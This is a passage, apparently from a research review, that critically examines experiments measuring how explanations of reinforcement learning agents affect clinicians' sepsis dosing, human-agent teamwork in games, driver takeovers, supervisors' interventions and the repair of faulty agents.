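The most realistic experiments concern sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Doctors in intensive care treat falling blood pressure with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. The AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning agent, learned from the records of about 17,000 patients to recommend doses of both. It assigns each patient to one of 750 states and chooses one of 25 combinations of doses for the next four hours.

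Nobody knows the best treatment for each of these patients, so researchers can't compute RAIR or RSR. They can measure how much the advice changes doctors' decisions, but a larger change is not necessarily better.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed both treatments for the next hour. Each doctor had four practice cases and 12 test cases, drawn from a pool of 24 patients. Depending on the case, doctors saw the patient's data alone or with one of three additions: what other doctors had prescribed, the agent's recommendation, or the recommendation with an explanation. The researchers compared doses for the same patient under different conditions.

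| Additional information | Average change in fluid (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' prescriptions | 70 | 0.04 |
| Agent's recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| Recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The agent's advice had a statistically significant effect on both doses, but the explanation did not add to it. Doctors took about as long per case with the explanation (83 seconds) as with the plain recommendation (79 seconds). On average, doctors in training rated the explanations' usefulness 2.22 out of 5, and senior doctors rated it 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the explained advice.

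The table gives absolute changes in dose, so a 50 ml move away from the recommendation counts the same as a 50 ml move towards it. An explanation that persuaded some doctors and discouraged others could have the same average as one that had no effect. Nagendran and colleagues also measured how close doctors came to the recommended dose, and found that the explanation did not significantly increase adherence.

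The explanation was also weak. It listed the five features on which the patient was closest to the average patient in the same state. This helps show why the agent assigned the patient to that state, but not why it preferred a particular dose. Some doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. The experiment is therefore good evidence against adding this list to a recommendation, but weak evidence about explanations that compare the expected results of different doses.

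In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) tested a display that compared treatments. They rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer data and asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients. For each treatment, the clinicians chose whether to start or increase it, stop or reduce it, or leave it unchanged. They received no AI advice for the first patient, a written recommendation for the second, and a recommendation with a feature attribution for the third. For the fourth, they also saw five possible treatments with the agent's scores and how often doctors had used each one.

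Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the feature attribution than with the text alone (p = 0.018), and the attribution also increased their confidence more. But the higher ratings again came without a matching change in decisions. Clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time with every display, compared with 33% when they had not seen its advice.

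Each percentage comes from only 24 decisions, so the 42% is uncertain by about 20 points in either direction, and a sizeable effect on agreement is still possible. All participants also saw the displays in the same order, so the higher ratings may partly reflect growing familiarity with the system.

The recordings show why a single rate of agreement can mislead. Sivaraman and colleagues found four patterns of behaviour:

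| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision without being influenced by the AI |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts of a recommendation and changed or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Followed the whole recommendation or rejected it |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

In 14 of their 36 decisions with AI advice, the negotiators accepted the recommendation for fluids or for vasopressors, but not both. Others agreed with the plan but wanted to give fluids first and wait for the result. A measure that only records full agreement would count these decisions as rejections. The negotiators gave the AI an average usefulness rating of 4.6, compared with 2.8 for the other groups. Usefulness ratings were therefore related to how people used the advice, but they did not predict which display would produce more agreement.

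Advice can also influence people who reject it. When clinicians received AI advice, full agreement with the choice that most senior doctors made without AI fell from 63% to 50%, although the difference was not statistically significant. Clinicians departed from that choice in 36 decisions with advice, but fully adopted the AI's recommendation in only six of them. The advice may have made them reconsider without persuading them to follow it.

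In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical-care physicians advice on six complex sepsis decisions of the kind on which their AI system performed worst. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. Those who saw a less prescriptive form of advice did so only 42.9% of the time. The physicians did better than the recommendations, but this doesn't show that they did better than they would have without advice.

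Simulations with deliberately unsafe advice can measure over-reliance more directly. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors assessed six simulated patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour. They used patient data and a mannequin, and an experimenter played the nurse. In a pilot test, doctors agreed with 93% of the researchers' classifications of the advice as safe or unsafe. Participants looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look more at the explanations beside the unsafe ones. Their ratings of the explanations' usefulness also did not match how much they looked at them.

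*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* used invented recommendations with four kinds of explanation:

- a sentence about how much higher the recommended dose's action value was than the alternatives'
- the predicted change in short-term mortality
- the five most important features
- the three most influential training examples

Most doctors rejected the unsafe advice, but the researchers had defined unsafe as an extreme overdose or underdose. They acknowledge that this may overestimate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. Smaller errors would be a harder test, because a doctor can recognise an extreme dose without an explanation. The explanations were invented too, so the experiment can't show whether faithful explanations from a real agent would help doctors notice its mistakes.

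## Live tasks: team score, delay and interventions

In a live task, the agent keeps acting while the participant reads the explanation, whereas in most experiments on advice the case stays the same. If a pilot spends four seconds reading why the lander fired an engine, the craft will have moved by the time they finish. Measurements of live tasks therefore include the effects of the time and attention that an explanation takes, which can be left out of a prediction test. The simplest measure is *team score*, the points that a person and an agent collect together, or the time they need to finish a job.

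### A cooking game with a learned partner

Researchers often use Overcooked-AI, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, to study how well agents work with people. The cooks carry onions to a pot, fetch dishes and serve the soup. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, paired people with a learned agent in a kitchen with a counter in the middle. In this kitchen, the cooks easily block each other but can save time by passing objects across the counter.

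The agent's policy has two levels. At every step, a network called the manager picks one of twelve subtasks, such as picking up an onion or serving soup, and a second network picks the movements. The explanations are sentences that describe the manager's choices, for example that the agent is going to put an onion in the pot. In a pilot test with eight students, a constant stream of these messages was overwhelming. The final system therefore sends a message only when the person is in the agent's way, when the subtask is essential for finishing a soup, when the agent has travelled far since its last message, or when it switches to a new subtask. It also waits at least six seconds between messages.

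The analysis covers 38 people, who each played four 80-second sessions. Fernandes and Sardinha randomly assigned each person to an agent that gave no explanations, one that showed its messages as text at the bottom of the screen, or one that spoke them aloud.

| | No explanation | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Average score | 125.0 | 112.9 | 116.0 |
| Improvement per session, in points | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
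| Felt bond with the agent, from 1 to 7 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

With text and audio combined, the average score was 114, compared with 125 without explanations (p = 0.136). Scores rose by 9.3 points per session with explanations and by 4.6 without (p = 0.087). Neither difference is statistically significant, but Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to an agent even if they don't improve performance right away.

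If scores rose in a straight line, people without explanations went from about 118 points in the first session to 132 in the last, and people with explanations went from about 100 to 128. People with explanations therefore improved faster, but they started lower and had not caught up by the last session. The explanations may have taught them how the agent behaves, or the messages may have distracted them at first until they got used to them. A longer experiment could show whether people with explanations eventually overtake the others.

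The experiment was too small to settle whether explanations help or harm the team. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in average score runs from a loss of about 25 points with explanations to a gain of about 4. Fernandes and Sardinha calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.86 standard deviations, or about 18 points. The observed difference was 0.51 standard deviations. If that were the true effect, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result only about 30% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation requires about 64 people in each of two groups.

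The effect of audio on the bond people felt with the agent is much clearer (p = 0.003). It passes the strict threshold of 0.0038 that the researchers set because they tested 13 questionnaire scales. People who heard the messages felt less of a bond than those who read them or whose agent was silent, and the last two groups did not differ significantly. Audio did not seem more tiring than text, since people rated their mental workload almost the same with both.

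### Intentions that the agent dropped

Fernandes and Sardinha attribute the weaker bond to the manager, which chooses each subtask from the current state alone, without planning ahead. At ten steps a second, it makes 60 choices in the six seconds between messages. The agent can announce that it is fetching a dish and switch to a different subtask a tenth of a second later, while its partner is still making room for it.

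Some participants noticed this. One in the text group wrote that the agent kept announcing one thing and doing another, so it was better to watch what it did. Another, in the audio group, had expected to become better synchronised with the agent but felt that it got in the way more with each session. The researchers argue that people treat a spoken intention as a commitment, so they feel let down when the agent drops it. A silent agent makes no commitments, and text is easier to overlook. One participant noticed the messages only in the last session.

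A fidelity test would probably miss this problem. Each message reports what the manager has chosen at that step, so the two would almost always match. But a teammate needs the message to stay true for the next few seconds. A more useful measure would be the share of announced subtasks that the agent completes before it starts another. If the agent announces 12 subtasks in a session and completes 7, the share is 58%.

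The paper doesn't report how often the agent dropped an announced subtask, so the proposed cause remains a hypothesis. The synthetic voice, which varied between participants' browsers, may have been unpleasant in itself. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving the same voice to an agent that must finish each subtask it announces. Fernandes and Sardinha propose building a manager that commits to its choices for longer than one step. They also describe an earlier Overcooked-AI experiment by Chenxu Wang and colleagues, who trained a separate network to predict the agent's future actions and showed the predictions to its human partner. Coordination improved, which suggests that people benefit from knowing what the agent will do next rather than what it currently intends.

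### Novices and experts in Minecraft

The people in the Overcooked experiment were experienced players, rating their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average. An earlier experiment suggests that experience matters. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) had people build a house with 89 parts in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building. Each person worked with an agent that collected wood and stone and made tools but couldn't build. The researchers measured how long each team took to finish the house. They designed the agent's policy by hand, as a set of small decision trees, rather than training it.

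Each of the 30 participants built the house with the agent three times, in random order:

- without an explanation
- with a status message, a short phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood"
- with the decision tree itself, in which the display highlighted the branch that the agent was following

Participants had first built the house alone. Their times fell into two clusters, so Paleja and colleagues called the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices. (Even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours.)

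Novices finished significantly sooner with the status message than with no explanation, but the decision tree gave them no benefit. Experts took significantly longer with explanations than without. Half of the participants also saw how the agent guessed what they were doing, which slowed the experts further. The researchers suggest that experts already knew roughly what a helpful partner would do, so following the display took them more time than it saved.

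In a separate experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play for each type of explanation and answered questions every two minutes. Only the decision tree significantly improved their predictions of what the agent would do. But in the building experiment, neither novices nor experts worked faster with the tree. The two experiments had different participants, but together they are good evidence that an explanation can improve predictions without improving teamwork. People also rated the agent as more intelligent and as a better teammate when they could see its tree, so ratings were a poor guide to performance.

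The difference between novices and experts needs replication. Paleja and colleagues divided the participants only after seeing how much individual speed mattered, and the groups were small. However, they divided them by how long each person took alone, which the explanations could not have affected. The paper presents team times only as charts of relative performance, so readers can't tell whether experts lost a few seconds or several minutes. The lower scores with explanations in Overcooked fit the pattern for experts, but that experiment had too few inexperienced players to test the pattern for novices.

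### Chess puzzles solved with saliency maps

Puri and colleagues measured a task outcome for SARFA, their saliency map method, by giving 15 chess puzzles to 40 fairly strong players, rated between 1,600 and 2,000. Some puzzles came with a saliency map highlighting the pieces that explained the move chosen by Stockfish, a chess program. The study compared SARFA with Noise Sensitivity and with a method by Iyer and colleagues that measures how much the chosen move's value falls when a piece is removed.

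| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 seconds |
| Noise Sensitivity | 40.8% | 71.0 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.6% | 102.3 seconds |

With SARFA maps, players solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than without a map and took about ten seconds less per puzzle. With Noise Sensitivity maps, players were also faster than without a map but solved fewer puzzles, so measuring only time would have made these maps seem helpful. Puri and colleagues observed that the Noise Sensitivity maps often confused players by highlighting pieces irrelevant to the solution.

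According to the paper's text, Iyer and colleagues' maps (last row) were slightly better than no map, but the table shows that players solved less than half as many puzzles with them. This contradiction is a reason for caution about the other figures as well. The paper also reports no test of statistical significance for these results.

Even if the figures are correct, the experiment tests how well players use hints, rather than how well they work with an agent. Stockfish is much stronger than the participants, so a map of its reasons is a hint about the right answer. The players did not have to decide whether to trust the program, and the experiment did not test whether a clear map of a bad move would have misled them. The difference in tasks may also explain why SARFA did so well here when its maps did not help people identify the goals of Ms. Pacman agents. A chess player only needs to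 know which pieces to look at, while someone identifying an agent's goal has to infer it from the highlighted areas.

### Three kinds of delay

*Latency*, or delay, can refer to three periods that researchers need to measure separately:

| Delay | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | The system begins to generate an explanation | The explanation is ready |
| Reading and answering | The person receives the explanation | The person has decided what to do |
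| Acting | The person has decided what to do | The person's action takes effect |

If showing the explanation, deciding what to do and taking control happen one after another, the total delay is the sum of their times. Suppose a pilot sees an explanation after 0.1 seconds, reads it and decides in 3 seconds, and takes the controls in another second. At ten steps a second, the agent has taken 41 steps by then. A faster explanation method could reduce that by at most one step.

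Xiong and colleagues timed the seven attribution methods in their benchmark on a 16-core desktop computer. For the lander, every method took less than 0.15 seconds per explanation. For the basketball game, which has far more inputs, TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds, while GradientSHAP and TabularLIME took about 10 seconds. At ten steps a second, TabularSHAP would finish well within one step, but the two slower methods would take about 100 steps. Ten seconds is also an eighth of an 80-second session of Overcooked.

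TabularSHAP is fast partly because it explains a tree-based copy of the policy, which someone has to train in advance. Its speed is no use if the copy is inaccurate. An engineer who studies recorded flights may prefer a slower method that explains the network itself. At 10 seconds each, 200 explanations take about 33 minutes, and the engineer can do other work while they run.

Reading time often matters more than computing time in live tasks, but survey experiments usually measure response times without time pressure, and those times include answering as well as reading. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations under a deadline. In a driving simulator, 23 people played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself. After a beep, they had 15 seconds to take control before the car reached roadworks. The researchers scripted all the messages,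 so there was no learned agent. Each driver experienced four versions and ranked them from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| Version | Average rank | Felt time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Explanation just after the beep | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Notice 15 seconds before the beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Notice and explanation 15 seconds before the beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

*A higher number for time pressure means that drivers felt more rushed.*

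Drivers clearly preferred an early notice, but adding an explanation to it did not change the ranking significantly (p = 0.648). With the explanation, they felt about twice as much time pressure on average, perhaps because the explanations were long. One describes a car that keeps changing lanes, suggests that its driver may be ill or drunk, and asks the participant to take over. It is 35 words long in English translation and would take 14 seconds to say at 150 words a minute, which after the beep would use up nearly all of the 15 seconds. One driver understood the beep but then forgot to take over because the explanation was distracting.

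Wiehr and colleagues had planned to test 48 people, but the pandemic closed their university. They report preferences, workload and trust but no takeover times, so the experiment shows which version drivers liked but not which was safest. Drivers may not prefer the safest version. Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* found in a simulator experiment with 39 drivers that they preferred more information, but that it might slow their response to hazards.

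### Why a count of interventions is ambiguous

*Intervention frequency* is the number of times a person overrides, corrects or stops the agent per decision, episode or hour. It is easy to record, but it does not show whether people step in at the right moments, so a fall may not mean that they have come to trust a good agent.

Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions, of which 10 are faults and 90 are sound, and a supervisor intervenes ten times. We can describe the supervisor's performance with two rates:

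Hit rate = (faults at which the person intervenes) / (all faults)

False-alarm rate = (sound decisions at which the person intervenes) / (all sound decisions)

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 10 | 10 |
| Hit rate | 9/10 (90%) | 2/10 (20%) |
| False-alarm rate | 1/90 (1.1%) | 8/90 (8.9%) |
| Faults missed | 1 | 8 |

Both supervisors intervene 10% of the time. Supervisor A understands the agent well, while supervisor B does little better than random intervention, which would catch one fault in ten on average. If an explanation halves the number of interventions, it may have prevented false alarms or encouraged over-reliance, and only the two rates can distinguish these effects.

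The rates do not include timing. A pilot who takes the controls just before the lander hits the ground has technically caught the fault, but too late to prevent a crash. A researcher can include delay in a total cost:

Cost = c₁ × (missed faults) + c₂ × (false alarms) + c₃ × (seconds of delay in correcting faults)

Suppose a supervisor loses 100 points for each missed fault, 5 for each false alarm and 10 for each second of delay in correcting a fault. Supervisor A misses one of ten faults, raises one false alarm and takes four seconds to correct each of the other nine faults, losing 100 + 5 + 360 = 465 points. Supervisor C misses three faults, raises three false alarms and corrects the other seven faults immediately, losing 300 + 15 = 315 points. Supervisor C has a worse hit rate and false-alarm rate but loses fewer points. An explanation that takes several seconds to read could therefore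 improve both rates and still make the outcome worse.

These calculations require a definition of a fault. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, provide a model from which we can derive one. In their model, a person can take over at any step, acts for the next h steps, and then hands control back. Each takeover has a fixed cost c. If we consider one takeover at a time, it is worthwhile in state s when

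V_h(s) − V(s) > c,

where V(s) is again the agent's expected return, and V_h(s) is the return to expect if the person acts for h steps first. Researchers can estimate both with simulator restarts, as they can for the reliance ratios. By this definition, a bad action counts as a fault only if the person could do enough better to justify the cost of taking over. A novice pilot may be right to leave a mediocre autopilot alone.

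### What makes people step in

Real interventions are harder to score than those in the example, because people rarely respond to a single bad action. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people as they supervised simulated robot arms that were learning three tasks. The researchers used separately trained action values to judge each step. The robot's chosen action was about as good, compared with the best available action, when people intervened as when they did not. What differed was recent progress, which we can write as

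V(s(t)) − V(s(t−k)),

the change in expected return over the last k steps. People tended to take over after progress had stalled or reversed.

Scoring each step separately would count a late intervention as two errors. If the robot makes a mistake at step 50 and the person takes over at step 80, the score would include a missed fault at step 50 and a false alarm at step 80. A fairer method would divide the episode into periods, count an intervention as a hit if it comes within a set time after a fault, and record the delay.

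People's corrections were also often worse than the actions of a well-trained policy. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to people using another strategy, such as grasping an object from the other side. An override can therefore reflect a preference rather than a fault in the agent. People controlled the robot for about 40,000 of some 200,000 steps (20%), but they took over fewer than 40,000 times because one takeover can last many steps. The experiment did not include explanations, so it can't show whether they would lead people to step in earlier or make better corrections.

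The meaning of a takeover also depends on who starts it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of methods, describes intervention as the behavioural opposite of reliance. It also describes a proposal that people are reluctant to switch to manual control, so they intervene only when their distrust is strong enough to overcome that reluctance. This makes sense when a person decides to override the agent. But when a car asks its driver to take control, a driver who obeys is following the system's advice, so frequent takeovers would be a sign of trust.

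### Takeovers with and without explanations

*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) studied such requests in a driving simulator. A small robot on the dashboard asked 30 drivers to take control in situations such as fog or roadworks. Half of the drivers received only accurate information. For the rest, a third of it was wrong. Every driver first used a robot that immediately described the situation and gave the reasons behind its message, then a second robot that gave reasons only when asked. Scripts controlled what both robots said.

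Drivers took over 1.54 seconds after the request when the information was accurate and 2.45 seconds after it when some of the information was wrong (p = 0.037). Whether the robot gave its reasons immediately or on request did not significantly affect this time (p = 0.91). Timing started only when the robot finished saying "please take over", so the result excludes any time spent listening before that point.

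Taylor and colleagues also counted how often drivers obeyed. When the robot gave its reasons immediately, drivers obeyed the accurate and the inaccurate robot about equally often (p = 0.63). When it gave them only on request, drivers obeyed the inaccurate robot less often than the accurate one (p = 0.035). The researchers conclude that full explanations made it harder for drivers to adjust their trust to the robot's reliability.

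The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Drivers ignored only nine of the experiment's 240 requests, so a few refusals could have decided the result. The robot that gave reasons on request always came second, after drivers had had time to notice the errors. Ignoring a request because one detail was wrong may also have been a mistake, since the car still asked for help in fog or at roadworks.

Menkes and colleagues tested people's decisions about taking over from an agent that had learned to drive on a simulated motorway. They planted a fault by replacing its policy in the leftmost lane with one that repeated a single action, either speeding up or slowing down. The researchers had scored many possible five-episode summaries by training a classifier on each one and testing how well it predicted the agent's actions in other episodes. Participants first watched a summary with either a high or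 a low score.

Participants then answered ten questions, each with two paused scenes, and chose the scene in which they would take control. Five of the questions had a right answer, because the agent was about to act badly in one of the scenes. People who had seen the higher-scoring summary chose correctly more often (n = 160, p = 0.02). This suggests that a model-centric score can identify summaries that help people supervise an agent. Because everyone saw a summary, the experiment can't show whether the higher-scoring one is better than no explanation, or whether the lower-scoring one misled people.

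The paused scenes also made the task easier than real supervision. Participants knew they had to choose one of the two scenes, and they were not driving at the same time. The questions therefore measure whether people can recognise a fault in a paused scene when asked, but not whether they would notice it in time, or how often they would take over when the agent was driving well. In a pilot study, Menkes and colleagues also found that if a summary contained a collision, people tended to match it with scenes that contained collisions, whatever the agent's speed or use of lanes. A summary that shows one memorable crash could lead a supervisor to watch for crashes and overlook other faults.

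Two other driving experiments varied explanations but did not let people intervene. In *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), drivers received no explanation, an explanation seven seconds before the car acted, or one within a second afterwards. In a fourth version, the car explained its next action and asked for approval. Nobody took control, because the researchers had told participants not to. In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), participants rated how much they felt like taking control. Specific explanations increased this feeling but also made people feel safer. If both can rise together, the wish to take over is not a simple measure of distrust.

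| Experiment | Agent | What the researchers compared | Interventions measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menkes and colleagues | Learned, with a planted fault | Two qualities of video summary | Choices between paused scenes |
| Teegavarapu and colleagues | Learned, still in training | No explanations | Live takeovers |
| Taylor and colleagues | Scripted | Reasons given immediately or on request | Obeyed requests and takeover time |
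| Wiehr and colleagues | Scripted | Warnings with and without explanations | No takeover times reported |

None of the experiments in the table compares live takeovers from a learned agent with and without explanations, so there is little evidence on whether explanations improve such takeovers. Researchers could run this comparison with existing methods by letting the car with the planted fault drive without pauses, withholding the summary from one group, and recording hits, false alarms and delay.

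## Finding and repairing faults in the agent

A supervisor takes over when an agent is about to fail, while a developer tries to change the agent so that it stops failing. An explanation might help the developer find a fault, and repairing it might improve the agent's performance. Researchers have to measure both, because either can happen without the other. For example, a developer may correctly conclude that a lander estimates its tilt wrongly but be unable to fix it, or extra training may improve the lander without anyone learning what was wrong.

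### A skill wrongly marked as unavailable

Xiong and colleagues at the game company NetEase describe repairing agents in its fighting game *Naraka: Bladepoint*. Expert players follow a left attack immediately with a skill called ShengLong, but the agents tended to attack twice before using it. Engineers usually handle such problems by guessing a cause, testing it and adjusting the agent. This can take many rounds, and training is slow.

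The team instead used TabularSHAP, their attribution method based on a tree copy of the policy. Over many games, the main influences on the use of ShengLong looked sensible. They included whether the skill was available and whether the opponent was on the ground. The team then examined an episode in which the agent attacked at steps 10 and 11 and used ShengLong at step 12. The main influence against using ShengLong at step 11 was an input that marked it as unavailable. This led the engineers to a bug in the programming interface. After an attack, the game failed to recognise that the agent was still on the ground, so it wrongly disabled the skill. Once the engineers fixed the bug, the agents learned to chain the two moves.

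The repair is good evidence that the attribution pointed to a real cause, because the problem disappeared when the engineers corrected that input. It doesn't show that the attribution saved them any work. An engineer who printed the agent's inputs at step 11 might have noticed the same thing. Xiong and colleagues had no comparison group, and they don't report how long the diagnosis took or how many times the method failed to lead to a diagnosis. Researchers are also more likely to write up successes than failures. A fair test would compare engineers with and without attributions on the same set of faults, and record how many they find and how quickly.

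### Experiments with planted faults

Testing whether an explanation helps people find a fault is easier when researchers plant the fault themselves, because they then know the right answer. Rachum and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Olson and colleagues kept a Space Invaders agent from seeing the position of its own ship. Counterfactual images raised the share of non-experts who identified the flaw from 57% to 90%.

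*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) used a debugging task to test ASQ-IT, a system that lets people request videos of particular behaviour. The comparison group watched fixed HIGHLIGHTS summaries. According to Rachum and colleagues, this group started with more correct hypotheses, and ASQ-IT users did better only after they had checked their ideas with further queries, so a study that recorded only people's first answers would have favoured HIGHLIGHTS.

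These experiments, like the coffee-making experiment by Singh and colleagues, measure whether people find a fault, but not how well an agent performs after a repair.

### A graph of rewards and risks

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) tried to both find and repair faults in agents that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. Their explanation builds on CAPS, the group's earlier method, which summarises a whole policy as a graph. CAPS groups similar states into nodes, gives each node a short English description, and draws arrows for the agent's actions, labelled with the probability of each transition.

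xSRL adds two numbers that explain individual decisions. Q_task is the usual action value, and Q_risk is its counterpart for safety, with the costs of violations in place of rewards. xSRL averages both numbers over the states in a node and displays them on the graph. Some agents have a separate safety policy that can replace their actions, and for these agents each arrow also shows which policy made most of the decisions.

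To measure fidelity, Shefin and colleagues ran each agent for about 2,000 steps and averaged the results over five graphs. They tested the original agent, with and without an attack that interfered with its actions, and three agents with safety patches. Two of these, AdvExRL and RRL-MF, use a separate safety policy, while the third, SQRL, learns the task and safety together.

| Agent | Actions predicted correctly | Error in risk | Error in reward |
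|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.4% | 44.5% | 30.4% |
| Original, under attack | 42.8% | 43.1% | 39.2% |
| AdvExRL | 34.3% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| RRL-MF | 31.7% | 48.4% | 27.4% |
| SQRL | 32.4% | 62.8% | 25.6% |

*For the two errors, lower is better.*

Under attack, the graph's agreement with the original agent's actions fell from 63.4% to 42.8%, which Shefin and colleagues attribute to less consistent behaviour. The graph predicted only about a third of the patched agents' actions. They state that errors in risk stayed below 33.5% even under attack, but in their table only AdvExRL meets that limit. The graph also correctly identified which policy was in charge 94.7% of the time for RRL-MF and 59.2% for AdvExRL. The higher figure is less impressive because RRL-MF's task policy made most of the decisions.

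The user study had 270 participants in nine groups of 30. Each group saw one of three explanations (the two numbers alone, the CAPS graph alone, or xSRL) for an agent with one of the three patches. Participants watched videos of the agent succeeding without an attack, failing under attack, and succeeding under attack with a patch. They then answered three questions about each version of the agent, unpatched and patched: what it would probably do in a high-risk state, why it chose that action, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They also picked the safer of the two agents.

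| Explanation | Correct about unpatched agent | Correct about patched agent | Picked the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| CAPS graph | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| xSRL | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

*Averages over the three patches.*

The results mainly support the graph, although Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combined explanation is the most effective. Adding the two numbers to the graph made no difference for unpatched agents. For patched agents, it raised accuracy by 3.7 points, or about 10 of 270 answers. Even if all the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. People with the plain graph were also slightly better at picking the safer agent.

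The results for each patch probably contain an error that exaggerates xSRL's advantage. The CAPS graph's scores are 80%, 40.2% and 73.3%, which average 64.5%, but the reported average is 73.7%. The averages would match if the 40.2%, for RRL-MF, were about 68%, which would reduce xSRL's lead for that patch from 39 points to 11.

Every group saw an explanation, so the study can't show how much people learned from the videos alone. The videos showed the unpatched agent failing and the patched one succeeding under attack, which could have told participants which was safer. (They were not always enough, since only 40% of the people who saw the two numbers for AdvExRL chose correctly.)

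The researchers, not the participants, found and repaired the agent's weaknesses. They used the graph to choose high-risk states and interfered with the agent's actions there. At a 50% attack rate, the original agent's safety fell by about 72%. They then added a shield that replaces the agent's action with a safer one when Q_risk exceeds a threshold. Patched agents remained safer than the original under the same attack, and AdvExRL was affected least.

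This shows that the agent was vulnerable in those states. An attack on an equal number of random states would have shown whether the graph helped to find the vulnerable ones. The risk estimate did contribute to the repair, because it triggers the shield, but a developer could install the shield without looking at the graph. AdvExRL also had an advantage in this test, because its safety policy learned to act as differently as possible from an adversarial policy, and the adversary in the test came from the same earlier work.

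### Restarting training at critical steps

Other methods repair the agent without a human developer. An early example, EDGE, identifies the steps that most influence an episode's outcome. According to Cheng and colleagues, its developers tried random actions at the critical steps of lost episodes and saved the actions that turned a loss into a win. StateMask's developers later reset the simulator to critical states and continued training from there. *RICE* starts some episodes at critical states and others at the usual starting point, and gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The increase in the agent's return then serves as a score for the explanation.

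But return can also rise because the agent receives more training, or because starting partway through a task gives it practice in states it rarely reaches. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested varied starting points without using any explanation. In a four-stage task, some agents with very limited networks could temporarily start at any stage, while their counterparts always started at the first. With the same amount of training, the varied starts led to a higher final return in all 20 pairs.

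A study therefore needs a random-explanation control, in which the agent gets the same retraining but restarts from randomly chosen states. *RICE* includes this control and a comparison with ordinary further training.

| Task | Before | Ordinary training | Random restarts | Critical restarts | Share of gain with random restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,649 | 3,664 | 86% |
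| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,970 | 3,983 | 94% |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.11 | −2.66 | 86% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,132 | 2,139 | 94% |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 16.6 | 33% |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 | None |
| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 11.7 | 17.0 | 21% |
| Malware evasion | 42.2 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 57.5 | 42% |

*Average final reward. The last column is the gain with random restarts divided by the gain with critical restarts.*

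In Hopper, where a one-legged robot hops forward, the agent gained 104 points: 79 from ordinary training, 10 from adding random restarts with the exploration bonus, and 15 from using the explanation to choose the restarts. The 15-point gain is smaller than the standard deviation of the results with random restarts (39 points), so it may be due to chance.

Restarting from random states achieved most of the gain from restarting at the critical states in all four simulated-robot tasks, but less than half in the four applications. The applications are therefore much better evidence that the explanation identified useful states, although some of their results varied widely. In malware evasion, the two kinds of restart differed by 8.9 points, with standard deviations of 7.6 and 8.7. The network that identifies critical states also needs training in the simulator, which random selection does not.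 A stricter control would use those extra steps to train the randomly restarted agent for longer.

*RICE* also has a theoretical argument for restarting at critical states. It gives an upper limit on how far the retrained policy can fall short of the best one, and this limit is proportional to

max over s of d*(s) / d(s),

where d*(s) is how often the best policy visits state s, and d(s) is how often the restarts include it. The limit is high if the restarts rarely include a state that the best policy often visits. The proof treats choosing critical states as equivalent to drawing states from a better policy, and assumes that a better policy always has a lower maximum ratio. The paper checks this assumption only in an example with two states. A lower limit also doesn't guarantee a smaller shortfall.

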